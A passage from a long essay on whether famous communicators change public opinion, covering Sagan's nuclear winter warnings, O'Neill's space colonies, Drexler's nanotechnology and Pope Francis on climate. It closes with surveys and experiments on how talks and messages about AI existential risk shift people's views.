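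The argument continued after their paper. That November, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), in *Nature*, showed that published estimates of the smoke varied so widely that the effects could be either minor or massive. Martin (1988) argued in *Nuclear winter* that politics had influenced both the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them. Readers of *Parade* had heard nothing about this uncertainty at the start, so they could easily take the later, milder estimates as proof that the first ones had been propaganda.

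### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait were threatening to burn its oil wells. Sagan wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate nuclear winter, according to *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992). Oil engineers had already dismissed the idea in *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded* (Los Angeles Times). The Iraqis lit the wells, and the hemisphere did not cool. Sagan later admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*. He wrote that it had been dark at noon and several degrees colder near the Persian Gulf, but little of the smoke had risen high enough to spread.

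Nuclear winter depends on smoke reaching the upper air, so the failed Kuwait forecast does not rule out that hundreds of burning cities would cool the Earth. It does show that Sagan was too confident about where smoke would go, one of the main points in dispute. He had also chosen the test himself, in public. Zimmer (1992) reported that Sagan had about two minutes on the television program *Nightline* to explain the forecast. His co-author Richard Turco said that on television the qualifications disappear and "you get saddled with one prediction, and it's hard to back out."

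Journalists began to cite Sagan as an example of a scientist who had raised a false alarm, and Zimmer wondered whether people would now trust climate modelers about global warming. It is less clear whether ordinary viewers lost respect for Sagan.

### A film that 100 million people watched

On November 20, 1983, between the *Parade* article and the *Science* paper, ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million people watched, then a record for a television movie, according to the Arms Control Association's *'The Day After'*. Sagan and Secretary of State George Shultz took part in the live discussion that followed.

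With so much notice, psychologists could question people before and after the broadcast. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before it and again afterwards, asking, among other things, how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. They thought several opinion polls had wrongly suggested that the film changed very little. In another study, students who watched became more negative about nuclear weapons, while 316 who did not watch became somewhat more favorable to nuclear warfare. Most similar studies did not find this pattern.

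None of these researchers could assign people to watch the film, and those who chose to watch two hours about nuclear war probably differed from those who didn't. Non-viewers also heard about the film for weeks, so comparing them with viewers may understate its effect. Still, if a film seen by nearly half the country had transformed opinion about nuclear weapons, even rough surveys should have easily detected the change.

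President Reagan saw the film early. "It's very effective and left me greatly depressed," he wrote in a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss. He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. A peace campaigner could have shared his wish to prevent war while protesting against the deterrent. The film made the danger vivid, but viewers had to decide for themselves how to prevent it, and many already had a view.

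### What fame cost Sagan among scientists

In the early 1990s, members of the National Academy of Sciences considered electing Sagan. According to Benford in *Popular & Pilloried*, the astronomers voted for him, but members from other fields, notably particle physicists, voted against him because they disliked his public persona. A member recalled in Discover's *Kinship With The Stars* that Sagan was one of the few people in the academy's history to win provisional election and then lose a special vote on his name alone.

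Scientific American's *Carl Sagan's Extraordinary Career* reports that leaks from the debate showed "the greatest contempt" for his popularizing, and that astronomers who disparaged him at meetings would call him for help when Congress threatened their spacecraft. People often defend the vote by saying that fame had taken him away from research. Michael Shermer, in a lecture for the Skeptics Society's *Three Views of Carl Sagan*, checked that claim against Sagan's career and found that he had steadily published scientific papers.

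Sagan's fame probably did keep him from being elected to the academy, but most of the accounts come from people who admired him, and the voting was supposed to be secret. Some members may have objected to nuclear winter itself, or to the way he announced it. In 1994 the academy gave him its highest honor and praised him for conveying the joy of science, so it was not hostile to popularizing as such.

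### When a warning becomes policy

Carson's readers could look for evidence in their own gardens and rivers. When she wrote, chemists had few ways to detect traces of pesticide. *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring* describes how a new detector, invented by James Lovelock, soon let them confirm that DDT was almost everywhere. Only a nuclear war could fully confirm Sagan's warning, and the closest thing to a test, in Kuwait, contradicted his prediction.

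Carson's warning was also easier to act on than Sagan's. The Agriculture Department could already cancel a pesticide's registration, and citizens could sue when officials hesitated. Reducing nuclear arsenals required both the American and Soviet governments to act, because each would give up weapons only if the other did, and a frightened public in one country could not arrange that.

Finally, people could imagine life after Carson's remedy. A farmer would spray something else, and a householder could stop spraying immediately. Many Americans had that choice, since the President's Science Advisory Committee estimated that they used about 45 million pounds of pesticide a year in towns and around homes. Sagan's remedy was also definite, but his readers could not carry out any part of it, and many feared that having fewer weapons would make war more likely.

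Two cases can't prove that these conditions decide the outcome. DDT was also an easier target than nuclear weapons, which were central to the defense of two superpowers. By 1971 DDT was losing its usefulness, and only one American company still made the basic chemical.

Carson comes closer to passing the five tests than any of the promoters. Millions of people knew of her, and her readers had trusted her as a nature writer long before she wrote about pesticides. CBS, senators and a cabinet secretary repeated her account, and even Monsanto's parody spread it. She could point to dead vines and silent gardens. Her influence is clearest in the president's order to investigate and the report that named her book, though many other people helped bring about the ban.

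Sagan was at least as widely known as Carson, and people still use the phrase "nuclear winter". But he lost the trust of some fellow scientists, and he had only a computer model to show. The superpowers cut their arsenals, mostly after relations improved in the late 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union at the time, said that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His statement is the best evidence that Sagan's team changed policy, but he made it years afterwards and credited Soviet as well as American scientists.

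## What happened to visionaries whose technologies did not arrive?

Von Braun, Edison and Jobs promoted technologies that worked. The physicist Gerard O'Neill promoted cities in orbit, and the engineer Eric Drexler promoted factories that would build things molecule by molecule. Nobody has built either. Both men used many of the successful promoters' methods, so their careers help show how much persuasion can achieve without a working technology.

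The historian Patrick McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin'*, uses the word "visioneer," a blend of "visionary" and "engineer," for someone who imagines a technology transforming society, works out detailed designs for it, and then seeks money and public support. His definition excludes futurists who skip the designs, but it doesn't require the technology to succeed. In *Taking It To The People*, McCray recalls that when someone at a lecture insisted Steve Jobs was a visioneer, he answered that Jobs lacked the technical skill. Jobs might qualify together with Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple with him.

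### O'Neill's cities in orbit

O'Neill taught physics at Princeton and in 1967 was a finalist to become a NASA astronaut, but the agency turned him down. Two years later he asked a group of freshmen whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilization. They calculated that a steel shell several miles across could hold soil, air and a town, and that spinning it would replace gravity. A cylinder four miles across would match Earth's gravity by turning about once every two minutes.

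Launching so much material from Earth would be very expensive, so O'Neill proposed mining the Moon and throwing the ore into space with an electromagnetic "mass driver." In 1974 he estimated that a first colony for 10,000 people would cost $31 billion, according to *Reaching for the High Frontier*, Michaud's (1986) history of the American pro-space movement. Apollo had cost about $25 billion. But O'Neill's figure relied on NASA's optimistic projections, and a NASA-sponsored study the next year estimated the cost at $100 billion.

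*Scientific American*, *The Atlantic Monthly* and *Science* all rejected O'Neill's early articles. In May 1974, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a small conference he had organized, and that September *Physics Today* published his plan for space colonies. Many readers were ready for it. *The Limits to Growth*, a much-discussed computer study from 1972, had concluded that the Earth could not support continued growth much beyond 2100, and the oil embargo followed a year later. O'Neill told audiences that space had room and materials for far more people, and that colonists could build satellites to beam solar power to Earth. He testified before Congress and appeared on Johnny Carson's talk show. His book *The High Frontier* came out in January 1977. The artist Don Davis's painting of a colony's interior included a suspension bridge that reminded people of San Francisco.

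Gerard O'Neill's admirers founded the L-5 Society, named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place. Its stated goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony. McCray says it never had more than about 5,000 members, while Michaud gives about 9,500 for 1984. By 1980 dozens of pro-space groups claimed a combined membership of about 40,000, and the number tripled in the next two years.

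Brusso (2013), reviewing McCray's book on the visioneers for a space society's magazine, credits a few charismatic people with turning the pessimism of the 1970s into the optimism of the 1980s. The dates would also fit an explanation based on the popularity of science fiction. *Star Wars* opened a few months after *The High Frontier*, and Michaud notes that the boom in space clubs came at about the same time as a boom in science fiction. The L-5 Society gained many of its early members at a science fiction convention in 1976. O'Neill did inspire some of the activists, but nobody polled the public in a way that could separate his influence from that of *Star Wars*.

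### Why Washington did not pay for a colony

President Carter took office the day before O'Neill's book came out, and space was a low priority for him. Later that year *60 Minutes* ran a report on O'Neill and his followers. Senator William Proxmire responded, "Not one cent for this nutty fantasy." In October 1978 the White House stated that another effort on the scale of Apollo was "neither feasible nor necessary." NASA stopped paying for the research in September 1979.

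By then O'Neill's supporters were counting on the solar power satellites, which gave the colonies an economic purpose. A federal study found no major scientific barrier to building them but concluded they would be expensive. Many advocates of solar power wanted rooftop panels rather than a giant centralized system in orbit, and people on Capitol Hill called the satellites "bird-fryers." The Carter administration cut the funding in January 1980, and supporters tried and failed to restore $5.5 million. The next year the National Academy of Sciences recommended that no money be spent for a decade on developing the satellites.

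The L-5 Society did win one fight. In 1979 it lobbied against a United Nations treaty on the Moon that its members thought would discourage mining in space, and the United States did not sign. Michaud thinks Congress acted mainly because it feared similar limits on mining the seabed. The society had found powerful allies who already wanted the same thing, which it never had for space colonies.

### Drexler's self-copying machines

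As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant. He later turned from very large structures to very small ones, and in 1986 published *Engines of Creation*. The book centered on the "assembler," an imagined device that would hold molecules in exactly the right position to react. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) writes that Drexler expected the assembler to make products of any kind without pollution, bring something close to immortality, and allow people to settle the solar system.

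Assemblers could also build more assemblers. If every machine copies itself once per round, the number doubles each round, and one machine becomes more than a billion after 30 rounds. Drexler expected this growth to let machines too small to see produce abundance, but a machine that escaped could multiply in the same way. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction," he wrote that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth." "Grey goo" became the popular name for the worst case, in which runaway machines turn the living world into copies of themselves. Freitas later analyzed several versions of this disaster in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* and concluded that careful monitoring could catch each of them early.

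The promise of nanotechnology attracted attention first. *Time*, *Fortune* and *The Economist* covered Drexler's ideas favorably, and software entrepreneurs gave money to the Foresight Institute, which he founded with his wife, Christine Peterson. The chemist Richard Smalley read Drexler's book in 1991 and later called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology." Smalley went on to win a Nobel Prize and to become a leading advocate of a national research program, which President Clinton announced in January 2000. Smalley's acknowledgment is good evidence that Drexler influenced policy, because Smalley was attacking him when he made it. McCray believes that scientists would have done the research without Drexler, though perhaps under another name and with less coordination.

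Three months after Clinton's announcement, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had designed software and microprocessors for 25 years. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots" differ from bombs because they can copy themselves. They would also need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. He accepted that the same technologies might cure diseases and lengthen lives, but he called for scientists to give up research on self-copying machines. In *Promise and Peril*, Ray Kurzweil (2000), an inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, described this proposal and replied that the technologies were inevitable and needed oversight.

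In November 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanobots attacks people. It became a number one bestseller, and Crichton promoted it in *Parade*, the Sunday magazine where Sagan had warned about nuclear winter. McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, calls the timing dreadful for supporters of the nanotechnology program, who were trying to get it written into law. They responded by supporting research on its social and ethical effects, and the National Science Foundation paid for two university centers to study them.

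### The quarrel with Smalley

Smalley feared that talk of runaway nanobots would make the field lose public support. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. He wrote that a machine would need many tiny fingers to hold the atoms and control a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms.

Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange in December 2003. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and would position whole molecules. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, don't need fingers either, he added. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water and can't make steel or silicon. Drexler said that his factories would use no enzymes. Tiny conveyors and arms would bring dry molecules together at the correct angle, he wrote, citing calculations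 from his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler could rely on very few reactions.

Smalley first objected to a design that Drexler had not proposed. His later objection was stronger, because Drexler had calculations but no machine that could settle the question. The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side and pointed out that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. The lack of a refutation is a reason to keep studying an idea, but a government deciding whether to build something usually wants more evidence than that.

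Smalley ended with an accusation: "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just spoken to about 700 students near Houston and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half of the essays assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and he found many of the students worried. But these were the best entries in a contest on "Why I Am a Nanogeek," so they are weak evidence about other children.

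The planners of the national program had largely ignored Drexler's contributions. Drexler said he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for work based on assemblers. By 2003 scientists were using it for many other kinds of research, and he had begun to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing." The New Atlantis argued that politicians in Washington still had his version of nanotechnology in mind when they voted to fund the program.

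### Most Americans had not followed the argument

In August 2006, 10 percent of Americans said they had heard a lot about nanotechnology and 42 percent said they had heard nothing, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Awareness of and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology and Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) reports 6 percent and 42 percent, respectively, for the following year. These surveys came two decades after *Engines of Creation* and several years after Joy's essay and *Prey*.

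Few people shared Joy's fears. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reviewed 20 studies for a network of science museums. In a 2001 web survey of 3,909 volunteers, fewer than one in ten agreed that 21st-century technologies were threatening to make humans an endangered species, which is almost word for word the subtitle of Joy's essay. A national telephone survey in 2004 asked 1,536 adults which of five risks was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the answers:

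| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Particles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrolled spread of nanobots | 12% |

Only 8 percent of the people in that survey had read or discussed *Prey*. McCray cites the study as evidence that the novel made people more optimistic about nanotechnology, but Flagg reports that the book had no significant effect on how they weighed risks against benefits.

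The fear had more effect on the people running the program. McCray remembers scientists and scholars at meetings in 2005 and 2006 worrying over coffee about what a film of *Prey* might do. The polls don't show the public backlash they were reacting to.

### One speaker with a promise and a warning

Drexler described both sides because he thought the danger made research more urgent. A country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would, in his view, in effect be disarming itself. Peterson said the 2004 survey showed that the institute's balanced message had been heard "loud and clear," but that is hard to believe when so few Americans knew what nanotechnology was.

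Other surveys found mixed effects when people heard about benefits and risks together. EPA's *Public Involvement Network News* describes a 2007 poll in which interviewers read a short description of both to people who had never heard of nanotechnology. The share who expected the risks to outweigh the benefits rose from 4 to 31 percent, though many had no opinion beforehand, so this was mostly a first impression. A survey by NC State and Arizona State University, on medical uses and human enhancement, found that mentioning risks as well as benefits slightly reduced support among people new to the subject but increased it among those who already knew of it.

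Candor may therefore help with an informed audience, but Drexler also had the problem that his promise and his warning depended on the same self-copying machine. Smalley tried to calm the public by saying that the machine was impossible, which ruled out the promised abundance as well as the danger. Meanwhile, the national program adopted a milder version of the promise, and Joy and Crichton made the danger famous. Drexler had supplied ideas to both sides but did not control how they used them. AI executives who promise benefits and warn of dangers take a similar risk, though they already have products to sell.

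### What O'Neill and Drexler lacked

O'Neill and Drexler both needed a sponsor. Von Braun had the backing of an army and then a space agency, while O'Neill's first NASA grant was $25,000. According to *Elon Musk, Visioneer?* (McCray, 2015), O'Neill could not realistically argue for colonies without a government program like Apollo. In the late 1980s, Drexler didn't want a government sponsor because he thought nanotechnology was too dangerous for a government to develop. By 2003 he was asking for a coordinated national effort, but the money was already going to other people.

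Neither O'Neill nor Drexler could show the public a working example of his technology. Edison could show visitors to Menlo Park his electric lamps, even if they didn't yet last. In 1977 O'Neill and volunteers built a model mass driver, which showed that one part of his plan might work. Drexler's supporters had computer models of machines that no laboratory could make.

Timing helped both men become known but did not help them get what they wanted. Worries about energy gave O'Neill an audience in 1975, but he was asking for another program like Apollo just after the country had finished paying for the first. Neither man had an event like Sputnik to make his plan look necessary.

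Losing control of the message probably mattered less. O'Neill disliked the L-5 Society's style and kept its founders at a distance, and Timothy Leary, the advocate of psychedelic drugs, took up space migration as a cause. But von Braun also relied on other people to spread his ideas, and Carson could not stop Monsanto from parodying hers. Embarrassing supporters do more damage when a promoter has no working technology to show.

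Another, simpler explanation is that the colonies cost too much and the assemblers may have been beyond anyone's ability to build, which more persuasive speakers could not have changed.

### Why a list of successes overstates charisma

A list of successful technology promoters isn't enough to tell whether gifted speakers were more likely to succeed, because it leaves out the promoters who failed. Learning that a promoter was a gifted speaker multiplies the odds of success by the share of successful promoters who were gifted divided by the share of failed ones who were. Suppose 90 percent of successful promoters were gifted. The odds would triple if 30 percent of the failed ones were also gifted, but wouldn't change if 90 percent were.

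O'Neill had the engineering detail, paintings, popular book and television appearances that people credit for von Braun's success. His case shows that these are not enough to make a technology arrive. It can't show how common they are among visionaries whose technologies failed, because McCray chose people who had promoted their ideas energetically, and dull promoters of failed technologies are unlikely to be written about.

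A few of those forgotten people appear in Michaud's history. In 1956 the aerospace engineer Darryl Romick proposed a giant space station that was in effect a colony. By 1963 Dandridge Cole had described a cylindrical colony much like O'Neill's early designs. Neither reached nearly as large an audience as O'Neill. O'Neill's skill as a promoter probably explains part of the difference, but he also had a cheaper source of building material and a public newly worried about running out of room.

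That attention did have some results. Jim Bennett, a student O'Neill helped inspire, moved to California and helped start several private rocket companies. Motor technology from one of them went into SpaceShipOne, which in 2004 made the first privately funded human spaceflight.

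## How far does a single speaker move opinion when the effect is measured?

Nobody knows how much O'Neill's television appearances changed Americans' support for space colonies. There is better evidence for some more recent communicators, because researchers questioned people before and after a message, or compared its audience with similar people who had seen something else. Most of the changes they found were small, and few could show that the changes lasted. Some people also moved away from the speaker's position.

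### The pope and the climate

On June 18, 2015, Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical, or formal papal letter, devoted to the environment. He told the world's 1.2 billion Catholics that scientists agreed the climate was warming and that protecting nature was a religious duty. Few speakers have such authority over so many people, and several research teams surveyed Americans to see whether the encyclical changed their views.

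The most favorable result comes from *The Francis Effect* (2015), a joint project of the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication and Yale University. The researchers questioned the same people in the spring and again in early October. Commonweal reports a sample of 905, including 222 Catholics. Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reports that the share of Catholics who were certain that global warming was happening rose from 31 to 44 percent. The headline of Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* credited one speech with a shift of 10 to 20 points.

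That headline overstates the effect. Francis also toured the United States in September, between the two surveys, so people were reacting to more than one message. When the researchers asked the Catholics directly, 6 percent said his views had influenced their own a lot, 6 percent said some, and 23 percent said a little. Certainty rose by 13 points, slightly more than the 12 percent who credited him with some or a lot of influence. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but something else was probably also raising concern that year.

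One way around this problem is to compare two groups over the same months. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used surveys of the same people from March and October 2015 to compare Catholics who went to church every week with everyone else. Influences unrelated to the pope should have changed opinion in both groups, so the extra change among churchgoers is a better estimate of his effect. Both groups changed, but the churchgoers moved further toward wanting action on climate change. Churchgoers who had doubted global warming also became more certain of it, though that result could more easily be due to chance. The estimates are probably too low, because the comparison group had heard about the pope too.

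Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that people who became surer of the facts were more likely to want action, and that this mattered more than coming to see warming as a religious issue. This is odd because a pope's special authority is over religion. In March, churchgoing Catholics did not trust him on global warming significantly more than other Americans did.

Results from the University of Pennsylvania were less encouraging. For *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), Li, Hilgard and colleagues interviewed 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical was published and a different 1,374 in the two weeks after. Only 29 percent of the second group had heard of it. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who had not. Conservative Catholics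 had to choose between their church and their political allies, and those who knew of the encyclical tended to rate the pope as less credible on climate change. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, Li says that the pope's appeal backfired with conservatives.

"Backfired" may be too strong, because the people who hear about a papal letter within two weeks mostly follow the news and may already have held firmer views on climate change. An experiment led by Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University avoids this problem. In May 2016, his team showed half of a sample of 1,212 adults a photograph of Francis and asked how familiar they were with his position. Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* reports that this made people more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, and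 that the effect was particularly strong among Republicans. But the photograph was only a reminder, and people can see climate change as a moral issue without supporting a tax on fuel.

Unlike von Braun and Carson, the pope also had a priest in every parish who could repeat his message, but most priests seem not to have done so. NORC's *New Survey on Americans' Views on Papal Encyclical* found that 31 percent of Americans had heard of the letter, and that fewer than two in five churchgoing Catholics had heard about it from their priest in the first month. If Katz was right about how ideas spread, Francis lost a good part of his audience because those priests did not pass his message on.

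It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. A June 2015 YouGov poll suggested that the encyclical had moved opinion about as much as a government report on rising temperatures had in January, and that report's effect soon faded. Landrum and Vasquez (2020), in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*, reviewed all the studies and described the overall increases in concern as small and potentially temporary.

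### Two famous documentaries

In 2006 former vice president Al Gore starred in *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about the dangers of climate change. The next year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize, and the prize committee called him "the single individual who has done the most" to spread understanding of what the world needed to do about it.

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, tested whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions on the buyer's behalf. The study used records of nearly 13,000 purchases from one nonprofit seller and a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played. In June and July 2006, just after the film opened, purchases within ten miles of those zip codes rose by 50 percent relative to purchases farther away. In other months, purchases in the two groups of zip codes followed similar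 patterns, and the seller did no local advertising, so the film is the most likely cause.

This is some of the best evidence that a famous communicator changed what people did, but the effect was small and brief. People rarely bought carbon offsets. Even among zip codes with at least one recorded sale, those near a showing averaged about one every seven months. Three months after the film opened, the difference in purchases between zip codes near a showing and those farther away had returned to its usual level. Most of the offsets covered a year, and Jacobsen found little sign that people who bought one because of the film bought another when it ran out.

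Surveys of viewers had a similar result. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied moviegoers and students and found all three increases named in the title. But the willingness students expressed right after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

The people who saw Gore's film also chose to see it. Jacobsen quotes a magazine writer's suspicion that "The converted saw the film and worried more" while everyone else went to *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, and Li and colleagues list his Nobel Prize among the events that may have helped make climate change a partisan issue in those years. Any cause whose best-known speaker is a politician runs this risk.

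The BBC series *Blue Planet II* (2017) is supposed to have turned British viewers against plastic. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford tested this with a randomized experiment on 150 people. Half watched *Blue Planet II* and half watched the original 2001 series, which has no conservation message. Before and after watching, everyone answered questions about the oceans and chose a snack and a drink, in either paper or plastic packaging. The researchers offered the same soft drinks in both kinds of cup so that taste would not affect the choice of packaging.

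Dunning reports in *'Blue Planet II' may not have caused a change in plastic preference* that viewers of the newer series learned much more about marine conservation but were no more likely to choose paper over plastic. With only 150 people, the study could have missed a small effect. Matilda Dunn, who led it, also pointed out that the series may have worked by getting people to talk about plastic and making it easier for politicians to act. A laboratory study can't test those effects, and this one also didn't test the effect of the presenter's fame, because David Attenborough narrated both series.

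### An evening at Harvard

The closest equivalent to these studies for AI is an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from people. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes. Then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

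Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the same questions by phone before and after the event. In one, people estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity if AI companies face little interference. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though 61 percent of them gave the same answer both times.

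How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject, by their own account:

| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
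| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Before the talk, the newcomers gave estimates similar to those of the other groups, so the differences between the groups appeared during the evening. After about an hour, the newcomers had also become much more confident in their answers. This fits the earlier finding that people without a firm estimate are the easiest to move. The experts' small decline means little because it comes from only two people.

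The points in the table are approximate because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone in a range as being at its middle. A change from 59 to 61 percent therefore counts as a rise of 20 points, while a change from 41 to 59 counts as none.

The study has more serious limits. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. People who have just heard a speaker can also guess which answer he hopes for, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and was far more worried than AI researchers in 2023, whose median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these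 limits. They also did not question anyone again later to see whether the change lasted. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, about half of the trusted speakers' effect had disappeared after four weeks.

Still, the result is believable as a rough upper estimate. A practiced speaker had an hour with willing listeners, and their average moved by 6 points. A television viewer who gives the subject three minutes between other programs will probably move less.

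### The same words from a different source

The Harvard study can't separate Soares's effect from the effect of his arguments. Measuring a messenger effect takes an experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, which attributed the same words to different sources. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), published by the IZA research institute in Bonn, reports a randomized experiment of this kind on AI with 2,142 Americans. Some read nothing, some read that AI could greatly reduce the energy buildings use, and some read that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland consumes. Half of the copies of each text attributed it to a scientist and half to a news report.

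Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing gave an average of about 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved its readers from that average.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news report | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to AI | +20.4 | +20.7 | +20.5 |
| Unfavorable to AI | −28.4 | −30.4 | −29.4 |

Framing had a large effect, while the source had almost none. Of the many other answers that Brodeur and colleagues compared, only a preference for refrigerators with AI depended on the source. With that many comparisons, one such difference could easily be due to chance. They also cite an earlier study of household heating choices, which found an effect from the content of the message but not from the messenger.

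This seems to contradict Hovland and Weiss. The results probably differ because the sources here were much more alike than Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. An unnamed scientist and an unnamed journalist are both ordinary sources for a fact about electricity. The experiment is good evidence that presenting the speaker as a scientist adds little to a clear message, but it is not evidence about a named billionaire whom half the audience dislikes.

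The large effects should also be discounted somewhat, because participants answered within minutes of reading, on a subject few of them had thought about, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. The effects on support for regulation were much smaller. The unfavorable text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 5 points on the same 200-point scale, and the favorable text lowered it by about 4, a drop that could be due to chance. The favorable text had a larger effect on support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, raising it by about 15 points, perhaps because the subject was close to what people had just read about.

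The unfavorable text also made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general and led them to expect to use chatbots less. The favorable text had no comparable effect on either. This fits Weinberg's remark about how hard it is to "unscare" people, but Brodeur and colleagues suggest the reason may be that their favorable text was mainly about buildings, while their unfavorable one was about AI as a whole.

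Specialists were harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; one from Bill Joy's essay on self-copying machines; and one from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth was an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

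Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did no measurably better than the magazine article. Participants liked Russell's text best. One, asked what was wrong with the reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Field suggests that AI experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people control or an agent they might not. That may be right, and it matches the experts at Harvard. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. Each text also had its own author and its own argument, so even a clear lead for Russell's text would not have shown whether his name or his reasoning was responsible.

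### Jobs, children and extinction

If the content of a message matters more than an ordinary messenger, it is useful to know which content works best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about the dangers of AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The study was done for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants the public to press for AI regulation. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition, and repeated this 15 times. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where many respondents call everything important.

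Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which did well regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by people's reluctance to think about death, and partly by the lack of anything in their lives to compare with an AI takeover. They admit that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI. The availability heuristic would also explain it, since most people can picture losing a job, and many had read about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The researchers note that Google searches for "AI suicide"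 were far more common in August 2025 than searches for "AI extinction" had ever been, even in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement about that risk.

The test ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's mind, so a message that came last of 18 could still have persuaded people. Three sentences are also a small sample of what someone might say about extinction. And a theme that people call motivating may not motivate them. In the foundation's own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

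Soares's argument about extinction moved people at Harvard, but the same subject failed here. The two results are compatible because Soares had an hour to explain how a computer program could end up killing everyone, while Trippenbach and colleagues had one sentence. The Harvard audience had also come to hear about the subject. Someone warning about AI who can get people into a lecture hall may therefore do well with a message that would fail on a billboard.

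### Three executives and one incident

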